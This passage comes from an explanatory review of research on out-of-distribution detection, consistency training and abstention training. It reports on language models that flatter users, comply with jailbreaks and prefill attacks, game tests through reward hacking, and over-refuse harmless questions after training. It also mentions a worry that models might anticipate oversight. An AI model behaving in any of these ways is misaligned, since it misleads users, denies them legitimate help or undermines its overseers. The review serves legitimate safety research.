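| 0.005 | 6.4% | 15.5% |
| 0.05 | 5.7% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 18.5% |

The smallest weight gives nearly all of the benefit. Making it a thousand times larger excludes another 3% of the outliers but raises the error by five points, which seems a poor tradeoff in most settings.

The conflict was also less severe with 200 classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Accuracy on noisy images hardly changed, going from 74.8% to 74.7%, but detection also improved little. The share of outliers accepted fell from 58.2% to 53.6%.

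Some researchers would say that a model is sometimes right to lose confidence on shifted inputs. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) points out that covariate shifts range from harmless corruption to artifacts that make a prediction worthless, and that no universal definition separates the two. Someone therefore has to draw the line for each task. In outlier exposure with a general web collection, the line depends on what the collection happens to contain.

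### A separate signal for outliers

The two-output design suggested earlier for shuffled reviews can avoid this conflict. Zhang and colleagues have the network describe a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and they use the spread of that distribution to detect outliers. They train the spread to grow on outliers without changing the entropy of the final prediction. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of outliers accepted to 5.9% and kept accuracy on noisy images at 88.0%, slightly above the original model's.

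This is strong evidence that the loss of accuracy is avoidable, at least for noise. But the method drops part of the original remedy by deliberately leaving the class probabilities on outliers as confident as before. The model may still classify an airplane as a cat with 95% probability, which doesn't help someone who reads only that number.

Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) also look beyond the class probabilities in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They learn one compressed description of the network's internal features for ordinary data and another for outliers, and flag an input according to which description reconstructs it better.

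Developers can also train a separate detector and leave the classifier unchanged, so the classifier's accuracy on cartoon cats can't fall. But if the detector rejects the cartoon, the user still gets no answer. Developers still have to choose between doubt and generalization, but they can now do so by adjusting the detector or switching it off.

### Better outliers, and fewer of them

Another response is to improve the training target. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, object that giving every class equal probability ignores real similarities. A school bus is an outlier for a classifier of cats, dogs and trucks, but it's much more like a truck than a cat. Their method softens the model's own prediction and uses that as the target, so "truck" remains somewhat more likely than the other classes. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, the share of accepted outliers fell by 0.6 to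 9.1 points, depending on the dataset. These gains are in detection, so they don't show whether the model copes better with unfamiliar styles.

Outliers can be hard to collect, for example when the task is translating from a less widely spoken language or listening for defects in machines that rarely break (*AP-OOD*, 2026). In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) instead generate outliers inside the network. They find the directions in which the features of ordinary data vary least, then move away from the data along them until a measure of strangeness falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles of its values on held-out ordinary examples. This range keeps the artificial outliers from being either trivial to spot or impossible to distinguish from real data.

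When dog breeds were missing from the training set, the new method reduced the share of outliers accepted from 80% to 0%. It helped much less on eye scans showing diseases the model had not learned, where the share fell only from 81.5% to 73%. On photographs of manufacturing defects, an earlier method of generating outliers raised the share from 27.7% to 70.8%. In the fourth test, the outliers were the training digits in different colors, and the new method accepted only 1% of them. But people would still read a 7 as a 7 after its color changed, so a better score on that test means the model is less certain about digits that people can read without doubt.

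A few outliers can be enough for simple tasks. In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) trained detectors to recognize one class of photograph and reject everything else. About 256 random outliers were enough to beat the best earlier method on 30 ImageNet classes. One type of detector reached an AUROC of 79.3% with a single outlier, but the researchers chose the outlier that gave the best test results, which a developer can't do in advance. With the worst single outlier, an ordinary two-way classifier scored 26.3%, far below chance. Detectors needed more outliers when the normal data covered many classes. Random photographs were of little use for detecting manufacturing defects, where these detectors scored 66% to 70%, compared with about 99% for the best specialized method.

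Liznerski and colleagues also tried using no training examples. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each image with "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and with "a photo of something". This way, a person specifies the task by naming it, which is much less work than collecting examples of everything it excludes. The AUROC was 99.9% on the ImageNet classes but only 59% on handwritten digits.

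### A trial on apple leaves

Most of these experiments use standard collections of small photographs. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tried several methods on a more practical task, classifying photographs of apple leaves as healthy or as showing one of four diseases. The training outliers were 1,600 varied photographs that other classifiers tend to misclassify with high confidence, and the test outliers were cars, textures and flowers. Shah doesn't specify which kind of false-positive rate the table gives, but lower is better either way.

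| Method | Accuracy on leaves | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 93.4% | 100% | 94.2% | 100% |
| Separate yes/no output for each class, no outliers | 94.2% | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 93.6% | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 92.3% | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| Extra "outlier" class | 94.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

Outlier exposure didn't hurt accuracy on leaves, and it helped a lot with textures. With flowers, it did worse at this threshold than giving each class its own yes/no output, which requires no outliers. Cars were harder to reject than textures for every method except the last, although no person would confuse a car with a leaf, so how obviously out of place something looks to people is a poor guide to how easily a model will reject it.

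Energy fine-tuning uses the energy, $-\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, computed from the raw scores $z_k$. Adding the same amount to every score changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities, so the energy can carry information that the probabilities lack. This training does not fully resolve the dilemma, since Zhang and colleagues found that it also reduced accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images, from 87.4% to 79.0%.

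The extra class did best by far, though the comparison favors it somewhat because Shah trained that model differently. Earlier results were less encouraging. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a reject class was worse at detecting outliers than equal probabilities were. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outlier class. It then recognized bottles and cans as outliers but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. They conclude that an outlier class works only if its training examples resemble the outliers that turn up later. Shah's training outliers were far more varied than cups and skyscrapers, and apple leaves are a narrow subject, so few later outliers may have looked more like apple leaves than like the training outliers.

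Training was also fragile. With a large outlier weight and a high learning rate, the model became uncertain about the leaves too. Training from scratch, which had given Hendrycks and colleagues their best CIFAR-10 results, did not work reliably on this smaller dataset. Shah left out one method that trains on degraded but valid images alongside outliers, because distorting the photographs more than ordinary training already did made the plants unrecognizable. The accuracy figures therefore come from leaves like those in the training set, and a grower with a different camera or worse light might get lower accuracy.

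## Training a model to ignore differences people consider irrelevant

Outlier exposure made classifiers doubt familiar objects in an unfamiliar style, because nothing in the training data showed that style doesn't matter. The second half of the remedy supplies that information. If $f$ is a model and $g$ is an edit that people consider irrelevant, such as replacing a word with a synonym, training should make the model invariant to the edit:

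$$f(g(x)) = f(x)$$

Invariance alone doesn't make a classifier useful, since one that gives every image the same label is invariant to every change. Developers also need edits to the input that must change the output, and they can find some of these using people's judgments of meaninglessness.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines both kinds of edit using an "oracle" $o$, such as a person, who gives the right label for any input. An edit that turns $x$ into $x'$ is irrelevant if $o(x') = o(x)$ and relevant if $o(x') \neq o(x)$. A model is too sensitive if an irrelevant edit changes its answer, and too invariant if a relevant edit doesn't. The definition also covers nonsense if the oracle can reply "no answer", so the model that kept its answer when the Tesla question shrank to "did" was too invariant.

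### Ignoring too much

To find out how much an image classifier ignores, Jacobsen and colleagues built one that they could run backwards, from its last layer to an image. That layer holds as many numbers as the image, but the classifier uses only the first 1,000, which are the class scores. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second photograph, but the network gave them exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of a standard 18-layer network. A similar attack worked on a standard 152-layer network.

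Researchers call such images metamers, which *MAME* defines as physically different stimuli that a system processes as equivalent. People have metamers too. A screen that mixes red and green light can look the same yellow as a lamp that emits only yellow light. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) studied stimuli that a network treats like a natural image or sound but that people often can't recognize. If two inputs produce the same activations at some layer, every later layer produces the same result for both, so the network's confidence is also the same. No threshold on the output can then separate the metamer from the natural image, and training for uncertainty can succeed only by changing the earlier layers.

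Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training loss, which doesn't reward a network for using every feature that matters once a few of them predict the label. They add a second classifier and train it to predict the label from the unused numbers. They also train the main network to make this prediction impossible, which pushes the relevant information into the scores.

Training a model to ignore irrelevant changes can make it more likely to ignore relevant ones too. A common defense against altered images trains a classifier to keep its answer under every change below a fixed size. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers with this defense were easier to fool than undefended ones when the change altered the true label. For example, a short pen stroke can turn a 3 into an 8, but if the stroke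 is below the size limit, the model is trained to keep answering 3.

A developer can ask people about similarity directly. In one common task, a person sees three images and removes the odd one out. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between a network's internal descriptions of images $i$ and $j$, training can raise the probability of the pair that the person kept:

$$P(\{i,j\}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}$$

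These judgments depend on what the person has in mind. Given a whale, a shark and a cow, someone thinking of shape removes the cow, while someone thinking of biology removes the shark. A network trained on a mixture of such answers learns roughly what people find alike in general, but not which differences are irrelevant to a particular task.

### From rotated photographs to flattering chatbots

Consistency training began with simple edits to images and text. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that trained models to make the same prediction for an unlabeled example and an altered copy of it, or to produce similar activations for a photograph and its rotation. The model's own output on the original serves as the target, so nobody has to label the copy. People still have to choose edits that don't change the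 correct answer, since a rotation that is harmless for a picture of a cat can turn a 6 into a 9.

For language models, the edits are cues added to a prompt. One problem is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. A clean prompt might be "What is 2+2?" with the options 5 and 4, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user likes the first option. Another problem is jailbreaks, which add text, such as a role-play, around a request that the model would otherwise refuse, so that it complies.

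Bias-augmented consistency training, or BCT, which James Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, works on the model's words. The untrained model, with weights $\theta_0$, first writes a reply $y$ to the clean prompt. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes that reply more probable after the wrapped prompt:

$$L_{\text{BCT}} = -\sum_t \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{wrapped}}), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

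Irpan and colleagues introduced activation consistency training, or ACT, which works on the model's internal state instead. Let $h_{\theta,t,l}(x)$ be the vector of numbers that the model passes on from layer $l$ at token $t$. ACT pulls the vectors for the wrapped prompt toward those that the untrained model computes for the clean one:

$$L_{\text{ACT}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\,\bigl\|\,h_{\theta,t,l}(x_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x_{\text{clean}})\,\bigr\|^2$$

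ACT never uses a reply, and it takes the average over all layers but only over the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on every token was unstable.

In a preliminary test of how well this could work, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed the wrapped prompt. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. The remaining 14% may be mostly ordinary mistakes. The model answers 61% of these four-option questions correctly without any suggestion, so if it spread its errors evenly across the three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one 13% of the time anyway.

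### Results on sycophancy

The training questions came from three datasets and the test questions from another, MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The table shows the share of questions on which each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and its accuracy when the user suggested nothing.

| Model | Avoids suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | Accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
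| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

The gains on the Gemma models are solid, with little loss of accuracy. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five models, BCT produced a gain of only three points. ACT's gain there was within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

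Much of the suggestion's influence also remained after BCT. Before training, Gemma 3 27B chose the suggested wrong answer 32% of the time, about 26 percentage points more than if its mistakes had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. After training, the excess was still about 15 points. By the same rough estimate, more than half of the excess remained in every model.

When Irpan and colleagues used target replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. They also tried preference training, which raises the probability of the clean reply and lowers that of the reply to the wrapped prompt. This worked best of all on the smallest model, but it made Gemini more sycophantic, and the share of suggestions it avoided fell to 73.0%.

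### Results on jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, the researchers kept only requests that the model refused when they were plain and answered when they were wrapped. They then measured how often attacks succeeded on two test sets, and how often the model answered harmless questions that look dangerous. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Training | Attacks that succeed: ClearHarm | WildguardTest | Harmless questions answered: XSTest | WildJailbreak |
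|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Preference training | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |

BCT stopped nearly all the attacks, but the model declined about a quarter of the harmless questions. The two harmless sets are small (86 and 105 questions). People rarely ask questions like these, so refusals would be much less frequent in ordinary use. The trade-off was better with Gemma 3 27B, where BCT cut successful attacks on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%. The share of harmless questions answered stayed at 93.0% on XSTest and fell from 97.1% to 89.4% on WildJailbreak.

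The extra refusals are unsurprising. Every target in the training data was a refusal, so a model could reduce its loss by refusing any request wrapped in strange text. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests with helpful replies to the training data would fix this, though they didn't test it.

### Two routes to the same behavior

ACT and BCT had similar effects on sycophancy, so they might teach the model the same thing. Irpan and colleagues checked this by tracking both losses while training Gemma 3 4B. BCT drove the activations for the two prompts further apart, and ACT barely lowered the BCT loss. The model can evidently stop following the suggestion while still representing the wrapped prompt quite differently from the original. Training Gemini with both methods at once gave about the same jailbreak results as BCT alone, possibly because BCT's much larger gradient dominated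 the updates.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found the same division with two more methods. One matches the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. The other matches activations inside the MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Training on any of the three internal targets reduced the losses for the other two, but BCT did not reduce those losses in the same way. The three internal methods shifted the model's activations in nearly the same direction, while BCT's shift was unrelated to theirs and pointed the opposite way in deeper layers.

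Gautam and colleagues conclude that a developer should choose the method based on the fault. Averaged over five models, matching attention left only 2% of the suggestion's original effect, and both new methods clearly beat BCT on sycophancy. Neither new method could prevent prefill attacks, in which someone else writes the opening words of the model's reply, because the prompt is the same with and without the attack, leaving no difference to remove. But BCT reduced the success rate of these attacks to zero.

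### What else the training changes

Gautam and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user rejects its answers again and again, which can otherwise lead it to write replies that resemble distress. They tested models trained against one fault on the others:

| Trained against | Suggestion's effect (untrained = 1) | Jailbreaks that succeed | Distress score, 0–10 | Success added by prefill |
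|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52 points |
| Sycophancy (MLP matching) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34 points |
| Jailbreaks (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34 points |
| Distress (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40 points |

Training against distress made jailbreaks succeed far more often. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep engaging calmly under pressure, which is appropriate when a user is merely rude but not when the request is dangerous. This is another case of excessive invariance, caused by training examples in which pressure never called for a refusal.

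Training against jailbreaks more than halved the suggestion's effect, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. The researchers see this as evidence that sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks share a structure. That is plausible, but the training didn't reduce jailbreaks in this test, so it's unclear what the model learned.

### Training on the model's own replies

BCT fixes its target replies before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this teaches models to memorize the wording of those replies. In their version, the model being trained writes a new reply $y$ to the wrapped prompt at every step. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and scores each token of that reply:

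$$\delta_t = \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{wrapped}}) - \ln p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x_{\text{clean}})$$

If $\delta_t$ is large, the cue has made the token much more likely, and training reduces the token's probability. Training therefore corrects the model at the points where its own replies go wrong. This requires more computation because each step needs fresh replies.

Across three models, users' wrong suggestions succeeded 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the on-policy version. The test questions were new but had the same format as the training questions, so this is weak evidence about other kinds of flattery. A stricter test used a separate attacker model, trained to break each defended model. The attacker succeeded on about 97% of new harmful requests against models without this training and almost none after on-policy training. For BCT,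 Han and colleagues report that 13% of attacks succeeded in their abstract but about 5% in their results.

BCT also did much more damage here than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers used it to train OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b against jailbreaks, the model's accuracy on three general benchmarks fell to single digits, while on-policy training preserved much more of it. When they trained the same model against sycophancy, it lost 15 to 35 points with BCT and no more than about 7 with the on-policy version.

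The method can also teach a model to address a risk that the prompt doesn't mention. In a third experiment, the frozen copy's prompt included an instruction that children under two should not eat uncut cherry tomatoes, while the model in training was given only a request for a toddler's snack recipe. Training pushed the model to give the warning without the instruction. On test questions from other areas of safety, on-policy training worked better than fine-tuning on fixed replies for two of the three models and matched it for the third.

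### When the model is misaligned to begin with

All these methods take the model's own behavior as the standard, which is risky if that behavior is bad. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, fine-tuned 108 models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT. The other five have the model write its own training answers, for example by keeping the most confident of several attempts, keeping answers that agree across formats, or revising a first draft.

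The four faults were reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task), emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here risky financial advice), reliance on a misleading clue, and sycophancy. The table shows the share of runs in which consistency training reduced the fault, so 50% means no overall tendency in either direction.

| Fault | Five answer-writing methods, 7–20 billion parameters | The same, 70 billion | ACT | BCT |
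|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 58% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | 61% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Misleading clue | 46% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| Sycophancy | 24% | 40% | 10% | 35% |

Overall, reward hacking fell in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, while sycophancy fell in only 25%. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking got worse in all ten runs. Ten runs per fault is a small sample, but the results at this size are a reason not to assume that findings from small models carry over to larger ones.

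Africa and Mani prove a condition under which choosing among answers makes a fault worse. Suppose a method samples $k$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score $S$. Let $\eta(s)$ be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned. Then

$$P(\text{kept answer is misaligned}) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\eta(\max_i S_i)\bigr]$$

If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, choosing the best-scoring answer can't reduce misalignment, and the expected rate never falls as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ never rises with the score, choosing that answer can't increase misalignment, and the expected rate never rises as $k$ grows.

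For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers flatter the user, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. A random answer is flattering 40% of the time. With three attempts, the chance of at least one high score is 7/8, so the kept answer is flattering with probability

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 0.2 = 0.55$$

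If the two rates were swapped, the result would be 0.25. If both were 40%, selection would change nothing.

The condition explained little of the results. In most cases $\eta$ was nearly flat, and methods that kept the only answer they sampled often worked as well as those that chose among several. Training the models on their own most likely answers alone reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%. Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of the improvement to training on text the models wrote themselves. They suspect that selection matters for sycophancy, which hardly changed under this simple training, but only one of the five methods differed significantly from that training.

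They propose that consistency training removes erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. Agreeing with the user is a simple habit that persists through almost any rewording, while reward hacking took many different forms in these models. The reversal at 70 billion parameters would fit this explanation if larger models cheat more systematically, though ten runs are too few to tell.

ACT and BCT cut reward hacking by about 50 percentage points, but these results need more caution. In one of the study's tables, MMLU accuracy after training is 28% for ACT and 26% for BCT, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model that can barely answer questions may also be unable to cheat on a coding test. The study's capability tables are inconsistent with one another, so the extent of the damage is uncertain. A study by Gautam and colleagues, which shares an author with this one, found almost no loss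 of capability with the same two methods.

The rise in sycophancy seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so even the replies to clean prompts were often sycophantic. But their example of a clean prompt only asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which gives the model no opinion to agree with. The loss of arithmetic ability could partly explain the rise, because a model that can't work out the divisor has little basis for correcting the user.

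### Who decides that a cue is irrelevant

In these experiments, researchers decided which cues were irrelevant by writing the clean and wrapped prompts themselves. A user's opinion is sometimes good evidence, however. One of Irpan and colleagues' examples of a cue reads "A math expert usually answers (B)." Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, and a real expert who is right 90% of the time picks B. With two options, the probability of B should rise to

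$$\frac{0.4\times 0.9}{0.4\times 0.9 + 0.6\times 0.1} \approx 0.86$$

A model trained to ignore the expert would stay with A. The sycophancy tests couldn't reveal this problem, because every suggestion in them was wrong. A model that always rejected the user's suggestion would have scored perfectly on avoiding suggestions. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have learned to ignore too much. A fair test would include correct suggestions from people with good reason to know, and check whether the model gives them more weight than a stranger's guess.

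Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to make such decisions explicit. They argue that sycophancy, bias and contradictory answers are all failures of consistency, and that developers should train against them together. A rule consists of a relation $R$ between inputs and a relation $S$ that must then hold between the outputs:

$$\phi = \mathbf{1}\bigl[R(x_1,x_2) \Rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\bigr] - 1$$

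The score is 0 if the model obeys the rule and −1 if it doesn't. For sycophancy, $R$ holds when two prompts ask the same thing but reveal different preferences, and $S$ holds when the answers mean the same thing. The template can also require outputs to differ. For example, a model that accepts one statement should reject another that contradicts it. The template would also fit a rule for nonsense, where $R$ links a question to its shuffled version and $S$ requires the model to answer the original and decline the shuffled one.

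They argue mainly that judging whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do much of the judging. They concede that a model could satisfy many rules by being too cautious to say anything, so they would combine the rules with ordinary training. They also discuss the worry that pressure to be consistent everywhere could give a model a stable picture of itself, which might help it anticipate oversight. They reply that a model trained to describe its own behavior accurately would be easier to audit. Their position paper includes no experiments to settle either point.

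The rule leaves open who chooses $R$. Pres and colleagues would have a model ignore a user's apparent race or gender when it has nothing to do with the question, but follow values the user has explicitly asked it to respect. Many cases are less clear. A toddler's age, for example, matters in a question about snacks but not in one about the oven's temperature. If a language model decides which details matter, it may overlook the same ones as the model being trained. Human raters could catch some of these mistakes if they judged pairs of prompts for a particular task, including pairs whose answers should differ.

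### When the clean answer is wrong or overconfident

Consistency training also preserves a model's mistakes. If a model answers 61% of clean questions correctly, the other 39% of its target replies are wrong, and BCT teaches it to repeat them whatever the user says. Developers can filter out these replies when they know the right answers, as Irpan and colleagues did for jailbreaks by keeping only requests that the model had refused. Without those answers, the training may make a model ignore a user who is correcting it.

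Confidence carries over in the same way. Averaged over the replies that the original model might write to a clean prompt, the BCT loss is

$$H(p_{\text{clean}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,p_{\text{wrapped}})$$

The first term doesn't depend on the training, and the second, which measures the difference between two distributions, is zero only when they are equal. So a perfectly trained model is exactly as confident after the wrapped prompt as the original was after the clean one. If the original gave 0.91 to answers that are right half the time, the trained model gives them 0.91 after either prompt. In practice BCT may increase confidence further, because it usually trains on one sampled reply per prompt and treats it as the only correct one. Irpan and colleagues suggest that this is why BCT's refusals were less varied than ACT's.

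For meaningless questions, consistency training could be worse than no training. A model that makes up an answer often makes up a different one when the user rephrases the question, and the user can see that the answers disagree. Consistency training would make the model repeat the same made-up answer, so rephrasing would no longer expose it. Pres and colleagues note that calibration, unlike most of their other goals, requires an outside source of correct answers, because a model's own replies don't show how often they are right.

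The order of training therefore matters. If a model already replies that a question makes no sense, consistency training can extend that reply to other wordings of the question. Africa and Mani likewise recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training. Their five answer-writing methods raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had trained only to predict text, but changed it by an average of −0.2 points in the version that Meta had also trained on human feedback.

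## Training language models to decline unanswerable and nonsensical questions

A model must learn to give a good reply to a faulty question before consistency training can spread that reply. Developers teach such replies through abstention training, in which the model learns to decline or to say that the question has no answer. This is harder than adding a reject class to a classifier, because a language model may need to decline for three different reasons.

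| Reason to decline | Example | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know | What color is a particular kiosk in Madrid? | "I don't know." |
| The question lacks information | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kilogram? | Ask what the dog weighs. |
| The question makes no sense | How high is the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution? | Explain that no such measure exists. |

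A model could answer the question about the Madrid kiosk if it had read more about Madrid, but it could not learn the dog's weight from any amount of reading. "I don't know" is a poor reply to the question about the board resolution's fiduciary intensity, because it suggests that fiduciary intensity exists and that somebody else could measure it.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-c$ for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

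$$p - c(1-p)$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If the penalty is 1 point, the threshold is 50%. With no penalty ($c = 0$), the threshold is zero, so the model should guess even when it has almost no idea.

Most tests use $c = 0$. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight well-known benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students facing a hard exam and argue that models keep inventing facts partly because developers optimize them to do well on such tests. They want to change how the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards are scored. Adding more tests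 for invented facts would leave the incentive to guess in place on the existing benchmarks.

The same incentive operates during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, an honest "I don't know" earns no more than a fabrication. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training of this kind often makes models less calibrated and more prone to wrong answers in other subjects. Its remedy is to have the model state a confidence $q$ along with each answer, and to subtract the squared error of that confidence from the reward. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

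$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr]$$

This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, and it still gains from raising that chance. Nobody has to choose a value for $c$ in advance, because users can decide which answers are too uncertain to act on.

### Why the rule does not cover nonsense

For a meaningless question, $p$ is zero for every possible answer, so any positive penalty should be enough to make the model abstain. In practice the model has to notice that $p$ is zero. If $v$ is the probability that the question is valid, and $a$ is the probability that the model's answer is right given that it is valid, then

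$$p = v \times a$$

A model that doesn't check the premise treats $v$ as 1 and uses $a$ in place of $p$. It might assign 90% probability to one answer being the best fit for the question about fiduciary intensity, which would clear the 75% threshold. A larger penalty makes the model more careful about $a$ but doesn't by itself teach it to estimate $v$. If every question in the training data has an answer, $v$ is always 1 and checking premises is wasted effort.

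The rule also gives a zero both to "I don't know" and to an explanation of what is wrong with the question. Similarly, the confidence reward does not penalize a model that invents a fiduciary intensity of 7.2 and states a confidence of zero, though the user still has a made-up number. To teach a model to handle nonsense, developers need faulty questions in the training data and a reward for identifying the fault.

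### Making questions that have no answer

An early source of unanswerable questions was SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 version of the reading-comprehension data behind the Tesla example. It added questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer. Most newer collections start with good questions and damage them, much as word salad is made from ordinary sentences, but the damaged questions are still readable.

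The simplest way to make a question unanswerable is to delete a premise. Kirichenko and colleagues took school arithmetic, mathematics and science problems that give background before the final question, and removed the background. Others alter a question so that it refers to something undefined. In an example from *Abstain-R1*, by Zhai, Liang and Kang, a problem defines a number $x$ and then asks for $x^2 + y$ without defining $y$. A model without the relevant training calculated $x^2$ correctly, treated $y$ as equal to $x^2$, and answered $2x^2$. Developers can also set physically impossible tasks, like the mechanics problems that Yang and Wang used, or ask about events after the model's training data ends.

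Damaged questions can contain shortcuts, just as alphabetized sentences did. If every unanswerable problem is a single short question and every answerable one has a paragraph of background, a model can learn to decline short questions. Pairing questions helps prevent shortcuts. The 50,000 examples that Zhai and colleagues used for reinforcement learning come in pairs, so the subject of a question doesn't reveal whether it has an answer.

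People judge little of this work directly. Zhai and colleagues had one language model write the explanations of what is missing, a second check the trained model's explanations against them during training, and a third do the same in the final test. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small Llama model, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time, to decide whether each reply was an abstention. Human judgment enters mostly when researchers choose how to edit a question, assuming that a person would agree that a problem without its numbers has no answer. This assumption is safe for most arithmetic but less so for multiple-choice questions, where the options alone may give a knowledgeable person a good idea of the answer.

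### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model should decline, to see how well models abstain without special training. Of the six groups of questions, two involve ignorance (unknown answers and out-of-date knowledge) and two involve incomplete information (missing background and unclear intent). The other two are questions with false premises, which come closest to nonsense, and subjective questions, which have no single right answer.

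The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly perfect on questions about things nobody knows to almost zero on MediQ, a dataset of medical cases with missing patient details. No model was best on every dataset. Average recall hardly changed with size across Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Abstention was 24% worse on average in two reasoning models than in the ordinary models they were built from, and it fell even on mathematics and science, the subjects on which reasoning models are trained. Raising the reasoning budget of one of the models from 512 up to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often filled in missing background themselves, sometimes after expressing doubt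 about it in their reasoning.

The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems, but the explanation for the scores should still apply. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested copies of one model that its developers had published after each stage of training. The stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention, as the scoring rule predicts when every training question has an answer. An earlier stage, in which the model imitated written examples, had already made it worse at noticing missing background, possibly because few of the examples lacked necessary background.

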